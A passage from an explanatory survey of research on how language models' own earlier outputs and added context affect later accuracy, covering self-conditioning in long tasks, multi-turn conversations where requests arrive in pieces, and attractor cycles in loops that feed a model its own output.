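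The researchers then masked the filler so the model couldn't read it. The only remaining difference was that the question came much further from the information. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on school maths problems still fell from 86.1% to 66.5%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 64.5% to 49.4%. Commercial models of the time were generally less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on the same kind of problem, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

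### The effect of thinking

The models in the running-sum experiment answered immediately. Qwen3 models can also "think" before answering, and the software then removes that reasoning from the history. With thinking turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever is in the context. Removing old reasoning may also help, because the model then works on each turn from scratch. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment can't show which explanation mattered, because the Qwen3 thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning and also had their old reasoning removed.

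Writing out steps did not by itself stop Gemma 3 models from making more errors after planted ones. The researchers had to leave the models' earlier reasoning in the history, because the models stopped reasoning without it.

The scoring also makes the result harder to interpret. A model that ignored its earlier answers and added up all the numbers again would answer −7 in the third turn above, which the published definition counts as wrong after an answer of 52. If the thinking models did this, they should have scored badly on an all-wrong history. Perhaps they started from the previous total instead, or perhaps the experiment compared answers with the true total. In the second case, models without thinking would have lost marks for adding correctly to a wrong number.

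Two other remedies had mixed results. When the researchers told models to check the previous total at every turn, Gemma 3 improved at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma 3 12B, and shorter windows helped more. This is possible because the model needs only the latest total from its history. But dropping turns also shortens the input, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing errors.

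### A ledger with three separate scores

A falling accuracy curve can combine several kinds of failure. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored them separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each record had a short code and two numbers. The model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the code in capitals and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its answers stayed in the history, right or wrong.

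For each part of the task, Serval measured the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. In 20 runs, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The hazard rates for copying codes and adding numbers stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5%. For recognising duplicates, the rate rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. A second machine gave similar results.

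Only the late steps included codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and the model often missed these. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in 3,740 cases after step 200, compared with once in 3,860 before. But it missed codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often late in a run than early on.

The rise in duplicate errors didn't require self-conditioning. When Serval counted only the steps up to each run's first error of any kind, duplicate errors still increased, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, though these counts are small.

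In another experiment, Serval planted an error by adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's answers at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the last valid count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps.

This differs from self-conditioning because the planted error persisted without making the model more error-prone. The model kept adding 1 correctly, so it made no new errors by Sinha and colleagues' definition of turn accuracy.

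### Context injection

Software often adds text to a model's context to help it, such as search results or reminders of the rules. Serval tested the effect of such additions by inserting a block of text before each message and removing it from the history afterwards. A block of irrelevant prose and invented codes caused counting errors in all 20 runs, and 63% of the lines had a wrong count. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers did not clearly change.

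Adding a list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors by about three quarters, but it also broke the counter in every run. Prompt length is unlikely to be the main cause. At step 100, the irrelevant block increased the typical prompt from about 5,860 tokens to 6,670, and prompts in ordinary runs grew well beyond that without a counter error. The list of codes was shorter than the irrelevant block, yet it usually broke the counter much earlier.

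Serval then tested whether reminders could protect the counter from the irrelevant block, using 20 runs of 200 steps for each condition:

| Text added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 37% |
| Correct count, before every message | 0 | 0% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 19 | 43% |
| Correct count, once after the first error | 15 | 21% |

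The single reminder corrected the counter for at least five steps in 8 of the 15 runs that needed it, but the counter later went wrong again in 4 of those 8. The experimenter's software supplied the correct count, and a real application would need its own reliable way to keep track of it.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a similar benefit with errors the models made themselves. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B tracked quantities such as budgets and stock over 100 turns. With the full conversation in the context, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions didn't get harder. Replacing the conversation with a correct summary of the current quantities kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary shortened the context, removed old mistakes and supplied the correct quantities, so the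 experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Newer models and errors made by the user

Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, but *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, released that year, as well as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave each model a question and a wrong answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion.

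On 43 problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the mistake appeared to be the model's own and 39% when it came from the user. The harm therefore doesn't seem to depend on the model recognising the error as its own. All three models got worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use up to 2,048 tokens for thinking.

That result is compatible with the stability of Qwen3's thinking models, because the tasks differ. The running sum has a new answer at every turn, whereas Nam and colleagues repeated the same question, so a model could copy the planted answer. When they planted ten copies of a wrong answer to difficult science questions, seven small open models gave that same answer in between 75% and 99% of their mistakes. A thinking model might be unaffected by unrelated mistakes in its history and still repeat a wrong answer to the current question.

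Nam and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning protects models from errors in their history. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 42.6% on three tests of social reasoning when its history contained three mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 46.3%, and reinforcement learning with errors planted in the training prompts raised it to 62.7%. Rewarding correct answers may therefore do little to protect a small model unless its training prompts also contain errors. The training did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

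Some models can carry exact information through long tasks. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. The model got the right result in most of the runs it completed. But *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds, reports that scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra fell as the number of steps increased. Neither study varied the errors in the history, so neither shows how much self-conditioning remains in current models.

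### Correcting the history but not the world

In the running sum, a corrected history is enough for the model to continue correctly. But an agent's mistakes can also change files or databases, and editing the conversation doesn't undo those changes. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang et al., 2026) studied 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan. The researchers left the plan unchanged, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then looked at the next two or three entries that had to be filled in or corrected, and counted how many ended up right.

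| History given to the new model | Entries that ended up correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Wrong action replaced by the correct one, which the agent never took | 44% |
| Wrong action kept, with a neutral note added | 51% |
| Wrong action kept, with a note explaining the error and giving the correct value | 66% |

The falsely clean history was worse than the one with the error. A visible mistake can mislead a model, but it also shows what needs fixing. The helpful note also differed from the rewritten action because it appeared as a user message and made clear that work remained.

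In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both whether a database change had taken effect and whether a message in the history reported success or failure. When the change had not taken effect, the share of tasks completed was 45% after a failure message and 28% after a success message. When it had taken effect, the share was 38% after a failure message and 49% after a success message.

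### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may differ from a model's own. An experimenter can make half the answers in a history wrong at random, while a model's own errors may be rarer or concentrated in steps that are hard for it. Nam and colleagues found that even randomly chosen wrong answers did harm, so errors needn't be typical of a model to affect it. But this finding doesn't show how much harm a model's own errors do.

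*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models play a controller, with either their own earlier replies or a real controller's words in the context. Averaged over all prompts, the real words did not significantly improve the main measure of similarity to the real transcript. With one overly detailed prompt, however, models that continued from their own replies got worse within ten turns and never recovered, while those given the real history stayed level for all 36 turns. The real history also showed the models how controllers talk, so errors in the models' own replies may not explain the whole difference.

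Researchers can also start from a natural error and remove its suspected cause. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined cases in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used an old value that the conversation had since updated. Hiding the source of the old value corrected 17 of 29 such errors. Earlier text therefore causes some natural mistakes, although the text in these cases was correct when written and only later became outdated.

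Evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. The agents in these records repeated earlier mistakes, but they may have done so because the tasks were hard for them.

A running sum also makes a model unusually dependent on its history. Without written reasoning, even the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested couldn't reliably add more than about six of the dictionary's numbers in one reply, so by turn 100 they had to use an earlier total. An agent that can reread a file or rerun a test has other ways to check its progress. But earlier text can mislead a model even when the model doesn't need it. Nam and colleagues found that wrong answers in the context lowered accuracy on questions that could be answered without any history.

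## Conversations in which a task is revealed in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details over several messages. If a model answers too early, its guess is already in the context when the missing details arrive. Language models score much lower on tasks given in pieces than on the same tasks given all at once. Their own earlier replies cause part of this drop, but blanking out those replies reverses only a small share of it on average.

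### The same task, whole and in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took about 600 tasks from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Each later message reveals one detail, such as his speed, the target of 60 or the melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably write "three hours". The correct answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

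GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The researchers did not tell the model under test that details were missing. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each task ten times in each setting. As a control, they listed all the pieces in one message. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
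|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Descriptions of tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores with the list were 95% of those with the original request, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. When the pieces were spread over several messages, scores fell to 61% of the original. The scoring favoured these split conversations, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and the researchers counted the best one. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

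The first version of the paper also gives the loss as 35%, in the caption of its opening figure. The average of the 15 models' losses in the results table is 39%, and Laban and colleagues changed the caption to 39% in the version they published in 2026. Both versions also describe a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a loss of 28%, but the average scores in the table are lower, about 66 for whole requests and 40 for split ones.

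The 2026 version won an award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the award committee (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged concerns about the age of the models but considered the conclusions still relevant. Later tests of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna also found substantial losses.

### Best runs and worst runs

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts. A model's "aptitude" on a task is its 90th-percentile score across the ten runs, roughly its best performance. Its "unreliability" is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the tasks lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points. They concluded that the loss came mostly from unreliability.

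These measures describe the spread of the results but not its cause. In four of the six kinds of task, an answer is either right or wrong. If a model solves such a task in all ten runs when it gets the whole request, but in only five when it gets the pieces, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The numbers would be the same whether an early wrong guess ruined half the runs or the split version was harder throughout.

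Making sampling less random helped much less in split conversations than on whole requests. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on whole requests fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. In split conversations it was 29.7, even when the simulated user was also at temperature zero. Rounding can still change a token in an early reply, and the simulated user may then respond differently, which makes two runs of the same conversation diverge further.

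Two messages were enough to produce the effect. On 31 of the more complex tasks, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points when it received the whole request at once, 49 when the request was split into two pieces and 71 when it was split into eight. Translation was an exception, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well two sentences at a time as all at once. A new sentence hardly affects the translation of earlier ones, unlike a new fact about melting snowballs, which changes the whole answer.

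### Repeating the whole request at the end

In another experiment, the user ended the split conversation by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listing all the pieces again. The model then had the complete request in one message, as in the control, but the old conversation was still in its context.

This raised GPT-4o's score on four kinds of task from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 for the same list in a new conversation. The final message therefore led to success in about 43% of the conversations that would otherwise have failed. A new conversation would have done so in at least 78% of them, even if the split conversation also failed every task that the new one failed. The earlier conversation evidently lowered the score even when the final request was complete and clear.

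Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message helped GPT-4o less, raising its score to 65.3. Warning models at the start that details might arrive gradually improved performance by only about 1%. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

### Misunderstood intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can do the tasks but misinterpret what the user wants. Training rewards helpfulness, so models respond to an incomplete request by assuming what a typical user would mean. When the simulated user then adds another detail without objecting, the model treats this as approval of its guess.

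Liu and colleagues write the probability of a response R, given a conversation C, as a sum over the user's possible intentions I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here P(I | C) measures how well the model infers the user's intention, and P(R | I) measures how well it carries out that intention. The paper argues that the failure is in the inference, and that larger models or better training alone can't fix it because the conversation leaves out information about what the user means.

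The formula assumes that once the intention is known, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect the response. This excludes the possibility that a model understands the request but copies a mistake from its earlier answer. The argument about missing information also doesn't fit the end of these conversations, when the user has revealed every piece, because models do almost as well with a plain list of those pieces as with the original request.

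In the earlier results, the models kept roughly 60% of their performance and lost about 40%. Liu and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a nearly constant loss of about 60%, which they cite as evidence that models share the same bias.

To test their explanation, the researchers added a second model, called a mediator. It read the conversation and rewrote it as one complete request, which it passed to the model doing the task. It followed rules that another model had derived from a few failed conversations and the corresponding whole requests. The table shows average scores on code, database queries, function calls and maths. (For GPT-5.2 with whole requests, the published average is 92.7, but the four published task scores average 91.1.)

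| Model | Whole request | Pieces | Pieces rewritten by the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss. But it both clarified the request and removed the old replies from the context of the model doing the task, so either change could explain the improvement. In one published example of its rules, the mediator is even instructed to use only information from the user and ignore the AI's responses. Separating the two effects would require adding the rewritten request while keeping the old conversation. Laban and colleagues came close to this when they repeated the whole request at the end, and the partial success of that experiment suggests that an unclear request is only part of the problem.

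The results are evidence against simple forgetting as the cause of the loss. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 without help and only slightly higher with a summary (54.7) or a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier messages (56.5). Liu and colleagues also put the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing order can't explain the loss in their tests.

### Learning from whole requests

Training can close much of the gap, contrary to Liu and colleagues' prediction. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer split maths problems the same way they answered whole ones.

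The researchers first trained each model on example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details, and answers only when it has them all. Next, the trained model held a split conversation, writing its own intermediate replies, while the original model received the same pieces in a single message and wrote an answer. They then adjusted the trained model so that, at each token of that answer, its probabilities after the split conversation moved closer to the original model's.

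The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original scores on whole problems, which closed 75% to 100% of the gap. With a little more training, they also recovered most of the loss on database queries and function calls. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models already had the ability to solve the problems. The experiment doesn't show which habit caused the loss, because the training both discouraged early guesses and taught the models to give good answers after their own earlier replies. The training also used the same kind of simulated conversation as the test, and real users may be less orderly.

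### Replacing the replies with "Acknowledged"

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of a model's own replies more directly. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B requests in pieces and scored only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower than with whole requests, by amounts that ranged from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen.

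They then replayed the recorded user messages, but replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

The average change is small, but many outcomes changed in each direction. In the 1,924 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since even a rerun with the original replies could reverse a few outcomes.

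The replacements also made the context shorter, which might have helped by itself. On a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues compared a single "Acknowledged" with the word repeated to the length of the original reply. The short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so a modest effect of length is possible, but length can't easily explain the whole gain.

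The effect depended strongly on the task. Neutral replies raised scores on function calls by 0.223 and lowered them on code by 0.133. One plausible reason is that an early draft of a program contains work that later messages only refine, whereas a function call is short enough to rewrite from scratch. Scores rose for four of the models but fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek.

Splitting the tasks caused an average loss of 0.186 across the five models, and neutral replies recovered only about a seventh of it. If the models' wrong guesses had been the main cause, removing them should have helped more. The neutral replies may also have done some harm, by deleting useful work or by encouraging another brief acknowledgement. But the result also supports part of Liu and colleagues' argument. Even without its own guesses in the context, a model still has to assemble a request from scattered messages, the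 last of which may mention only one detail.

### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also tested which earlier replies mattered. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse when given the request in pieces than when given it whole. In each conversation, they replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", replayed the later user messages, and had the model generate all its later replies again.

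On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the final score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of the conversations, and several helped in two thirds of those. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on the effect of replacing it. This suggests that many conversations have no single turning point, and that deleting the oldest replies would be a poor way to remove the harmful ones.

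Among the 157 selected conversations with right-or-wrong answers, 48.4% had at least one replacement that turned failure into success. This figure is high partly because each conversation had about six chances. If any disturbance had a 10% chance of turning a failed run into a success, six attempts would do so for 47% of failed runs. When Li and colleagues reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

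A replay also can't show how a real user would have reacted to different replies, because the recorded user was responding to the original ones. Suppose a model asks whether Jay is working alone and the user writes "No, with his sister." If the researchers replace the question with "Acknowledged", the user's message answers a question nobody asked. A user who got only "Acknowledged" might have stated the whole problem more clearly. The experiments therefore measure the effect of the replies when the user's messages stay fixed, and omit any effect the replies would have by changing what the user writes.

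### Conversations with real users

Real conversations depend less on earlier turns than these tests do. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied public records of chatbot conversations and found that 36.4% of messages after the first could be answered without any earlier text. They replayed the conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5 compare the new responses.

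Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better responses than keeping the full text. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially. Most of the original replies came from other models, so these results are more about assistant text in general than about a model's own text.

In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, then asked for the same with t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from its earlier reply, which was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote correct code when that reply was left out of its context. Deleting all assistant replies would prevent some mistakes like this, but it would make other requests impossible to answer, such as a request to correct the second reference in a list the model had written.

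### After a personal disclosure

Outside such tasks, it is harder to say how much history should matter. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated users who talked about themselves at four levels, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. They then gave a model the same message after different histories and measured 26 behaviours, such as offering empathy or accepting the user's interpretation of events.

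Of 832 comparisons across four models, 119 showed a statistically significant difference. The most common difference was whether the model accepted or challenged the user's account. For example, one user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. When the earlier conversation had gradually become more personal, Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". When the earlier conversation had been deeply personal throughout, it described the same activities as a "shield" against the user's real feelings.

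Changing the order of the disclosures, while keeping their average depth and the depth and position of the most personal one, produced significant differences in only 6 of 832 comparisons. Varying both the depth of the disclosures and the time spent at that depth produced differences in 85 of 416. These results look more like what Page calls "phat" dependence, where the outcome depends on which events occurred but not on their order, than path dependence in the strict sense. The tests can't establish whether depth, duration or recency mattered most.

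To see how long the effects lasted, Kwok and colleagues had some users progress to a vulnerable disclosure and then return to public facts for four turns. Right after the disclosure, 38 combinations of model and behaviour showed a difference from conversations that had stayed shallow. Four turns later, 30 still did, but the median difference had fallen to 58% of its original size. Part of this drop may reflect how the researchers chose the 38, since differences that stand out in a first measurement tend to be overestimates. Four turns are too few to show whether the effects eventually disappear.

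These lasting effects aren't necessarily mistakes. One user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project, then returned to practical matters. When the user later mentioned looking for the project's marking criteria, the model advised them to stop and ask an adult for help if the search set off another attack. Some users would find this considerate and others intrusive, so the response can't be graded against an answer key.

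### Finding the misunderstood message

Restarting a failed conversation removes the misunderstanding, but also everything the user has explained correctly. Loci, a method introduced in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026), is designed to remove only the misunderstanding. It keeps a list of the requirements that the assistant has inferred. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci checks every other option to see which recorded requirements would have to be wrong for the user to want it.

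Suppose an assistant searching for a flight has recorded the requirements "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under $200", and the user rejects the only flight that meets all three, leaving four others. Loci multiplies a flight's weight by 0.9 for each requirement it meets and by 0.1 for each one it breaks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Flight | Requirements it breaks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
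| 1 | Before 6 p.m. | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| 2 | Before 6 p.m. | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| 3 | Direct | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| 4 | Before 6 p.m., under $200 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 |

The weights add up to 0.252. Flights that violate the "before 6 p.m." requirement account for 0.171 of this, so the probability that this requirement is wrong is 68%. The probability is 32% for "direct" and 4% for "under $200". These add up to more than 100% because several requirements can be wrong at once. Loci then deletes the requirement most likely to be wrong, asks the user to confirm it, or leaves the list unchanged, depending on how high its probability is.

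Morosini and colleagues tested the Loci method on a game in which the assistant identifies a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. They planted errors in half of the assistant's interpretations. In failed games, the interpretation that Loci ranked most suspect was wrong 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method.

In freer conversations between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, where the misunderstandings arose naturally, Loci needed an average of 8 further exchanges to reach the right answer. Checking the most recent interpretations first took 20, and starting again took 42. Starting again took so many exchanges because the assistant forgot everything except that its last guess was wrong. Laban and colleagues advise carrying the user's requirements into the new conversation, which avoids this loss.

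The method needs a complete list of what the user might want, which a game or a flight database can supply but an open-ended writing task can't. It also assumes that the user's goal stays the same. If a user rejects a flight because their plans have changed, Loci will search for a misunderstanding even though there was none.

Recovery took longer when Llama 3.1 8B chose which of its own interpretations to check for the mistake than when Loci chose, and using Loci reduced the number of further exchanges by 41%. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the misunderstanding that caused the failure may also distort the model's diagnosis of it.

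## Feeding a model its own output again and again

When a program returns a model's output to it as the next input, the model has only its own text to work from, without the new information a user supplies in a conversation, and small habits can build up. A model that keeps paraphrasing its own paraphrases soon alternates between two wordings. Two copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk to each other usually ended up exchanging spiritual poetry. People call such patterns attractors, a term from the mathematics of repeated processes, but similar outputs aren't enough to show that a loop has an attractor.

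### Fixed points, cycles and basins

A repeated process applies the same operation to its own result. Suppose a model paraphrases a sentence, then paraphrases the paraphrase, and so on. In this invented example, it always responds to the same sentence in the same way:

| The model reads | The model writes |
|---|---|
| The shop closes its doors at 6 p.m. | The store shuts at six. |
| The store shuts at six. | The shop closes at six o'clock. |
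| The shop closes at six o'clock. | The store shuts at six. |

Whichever of these sentences the loop starts from, it ends up alternating between "The store shuts at six" and "The shop closes at six o'clock", which is a cycle of length two. A sentence that the model returned unchanged would be a fixed point. A cycle or fixed point is an attractor if runs that start elsewhere end up in it, and its basin is the set of starting texts that lead to it.

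Without randomness, a loop with a limit on text length must eventually repeat, because only finitely many texts fit within the limit. A cycle is therefore informative only if the loop reaches it quickly or from many starting points. With random sampling, a run can leave a cycle, so an attractor then means a pattern that runs tend to return to.

### Three update rules

The software that runs the loop needs a rule for building each new input. Kaplanski (2026) compares three in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*. Suppose the model reads text A and writes text B. An append rule makes the next input A followed by B. A replace rule makes it B alone. A dialogue rule keeps both texts but labels them as turns by different speakers, and the model then replies as the other speaker.

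Under the replace rule, later output depends only on B, so two runs that reach B by different routes continue in the same way, apart from random sampling. Under the other rules, the text that led to B stays in the context and can still affect what the model writes.

### Paraphrases of paraphrases

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a replace rule in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrase each of 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. In each round, the software generated ten candidate paraphrases and used the most probable one in the next round.

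The researchers measured the distance between two texts by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

A perfect score alone doesn't show a cycle, because a text that had stopped changing would also get one. Comparing every round with every other gives better evidence. Paraphrases from even rounds resembled each other, as did those from odd rounds, but the two groups differed.

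Wang and colleagues say the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or making it more formal, gave scores between 0.65 and 0.87. When the model saw both the current and previous versions and had to write something different from either, the cycle grew to three wordings.

The researchers also describe the cycle as self-reinforcement. In the basic experiment, however, the model received only the latest paraphrase, so it couldn't copy a wording from two rounds earlier. It must have generated that wording again from the latest paraphrase, which makes the cycle different from self-conditioning.

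The cycle was hard to break. It persisted when the software picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when it alternated between four models. Higher temperatures made successive texts differ more but didn't remove the pattern, and still higher ones produced nonsense. Other changes weakened it:

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
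| Replacing words with synonyms (5% of the text per round) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words (5%) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words (5%) | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Even a score of 0.67 indicates a strong pattern, because it means that texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, whereas a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68. Always continuing with the most likely candidate probably strengthened the cycles, since choosing a candidate at random reduced them.

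### Loops that converge and loops that wander

The instruction given to the model matters as much as the model itself. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 50 steps, starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop the model repeatedly rewrote the sentence to sound more natural, and in the other it summarised the sentence and then negated its main idea.

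Tacheny measured similarity in meaning with a score calibrated against human judgements, where 1 means the same meaning. In the rewriting loop, consecutive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original settled near 0.75. In the negating loop, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

Tacheny calls the centre of any sufficiently long stretch of similar sentences an attractor. The rewriting loop had five, two or one, depending on how similar the sentences had to be. The negating loop had none, but the method only detects runs of similar consecutive sentences, so it would miss a cycle that alternated between a claim and its opposite. The experiment used only one starting sentence, so it can't show how wide a range of starting sentences leads to any attractor.

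Tacheny's rewriting loop converged, while the paraphrases that Wang and colleagues studied kept alternating. The two results are compatible because Tacheny measured meaning, while Wang and colleagues measured wording. When a model alternates between two sentences that mean the same thing, the wording cycles but the meaning stays at a fixed point.

### Pushing a loop off course

A direct way to test for an attractor is to disturb the loop and see whether the text returns to its earlier pattern. Kaplanski did this with GPT-4o-mini in loops of 30 steps, inserting a passage of 5 to 400 tokens at a chosen step. Kaplanski grouped the recent text of each run into clusters by similarity, then checked which cluster the run was in before the insertion, immediately afterwards and at the end.

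In the main experiment, the model repeatedly continued a text. The software added each continuation to the end and kept only the latest 12,000 characters. The inserted passages looked like text that the same kind of loop would naturally produce.

| Question | Result with up to 400 inserted tokens |
|---|---|
| How often did a run end in a different cluster? | Up to 67% |
| How often did two undisturbed runs from the same prompt end in different clusters? | About 35% |
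| How much did the insertion add to this baseline? | Up to 32 percentage points |
| How often did a run leave its cluster at once and end outside it? | Up to 36% |
| How often did a run move to a new cluster at once and end in that same cluster? | About 16% |

Inserting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster. Random sampling alone separated 35% of undisturbed pairs, so the insertion accounts for only about 15 of the 50 percentage points, and the loop is harder to redirect than the 50% rate alone would suggest. Off-topic passages led to a different ending in only 22% to 26% of runs, which is no more than chance.

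In one place, Kaplanski describes a changed ending as a difference from an undisturbed twin, but the formal definition compares the run with its own cluster before the insertion. The 35% figure is the right baseline only for the comparison with a twin. For the formal definition, the baseline should be how often an undisturbed run leaves its own earlier cluster.

Kaplanski also counted runs that left their cluster immediately after the insertion and were still away at the end, because even a correct baseline doesn't show whether a change lasts. A run may leave its cluster after the insertion, return, and later drift away by chance.

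Whether changes lasted depended on how much text the software kept. With the 12,000-character limit, the inserted passage dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps. When the software kept the full history, the share of runs that ended outside their original cluster passed 50% at around 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% at 1,500. These results show the continuing effect of a passage that was still in the context, so they don't show whether the loop would stay in its new pattern without it.

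Varied passages also had more effect than repetition. At doses of 1,500 tokens or more, 74% to 79% of runs ended outside their original cluster after the software inserted several different passages, compared with 54% to 58% after it repeated the same content.

At high doses, the stricter measure, ending in the same new cluster, fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000. After Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the figures were 53%, 46% and 46%, so much of the dip came from when and how Kaplanski measured the clusters. Immediately after a large insertion, the recent text is mostly the inserted passage, so the "new cluster" may describe that passage better than anything the model wrote.

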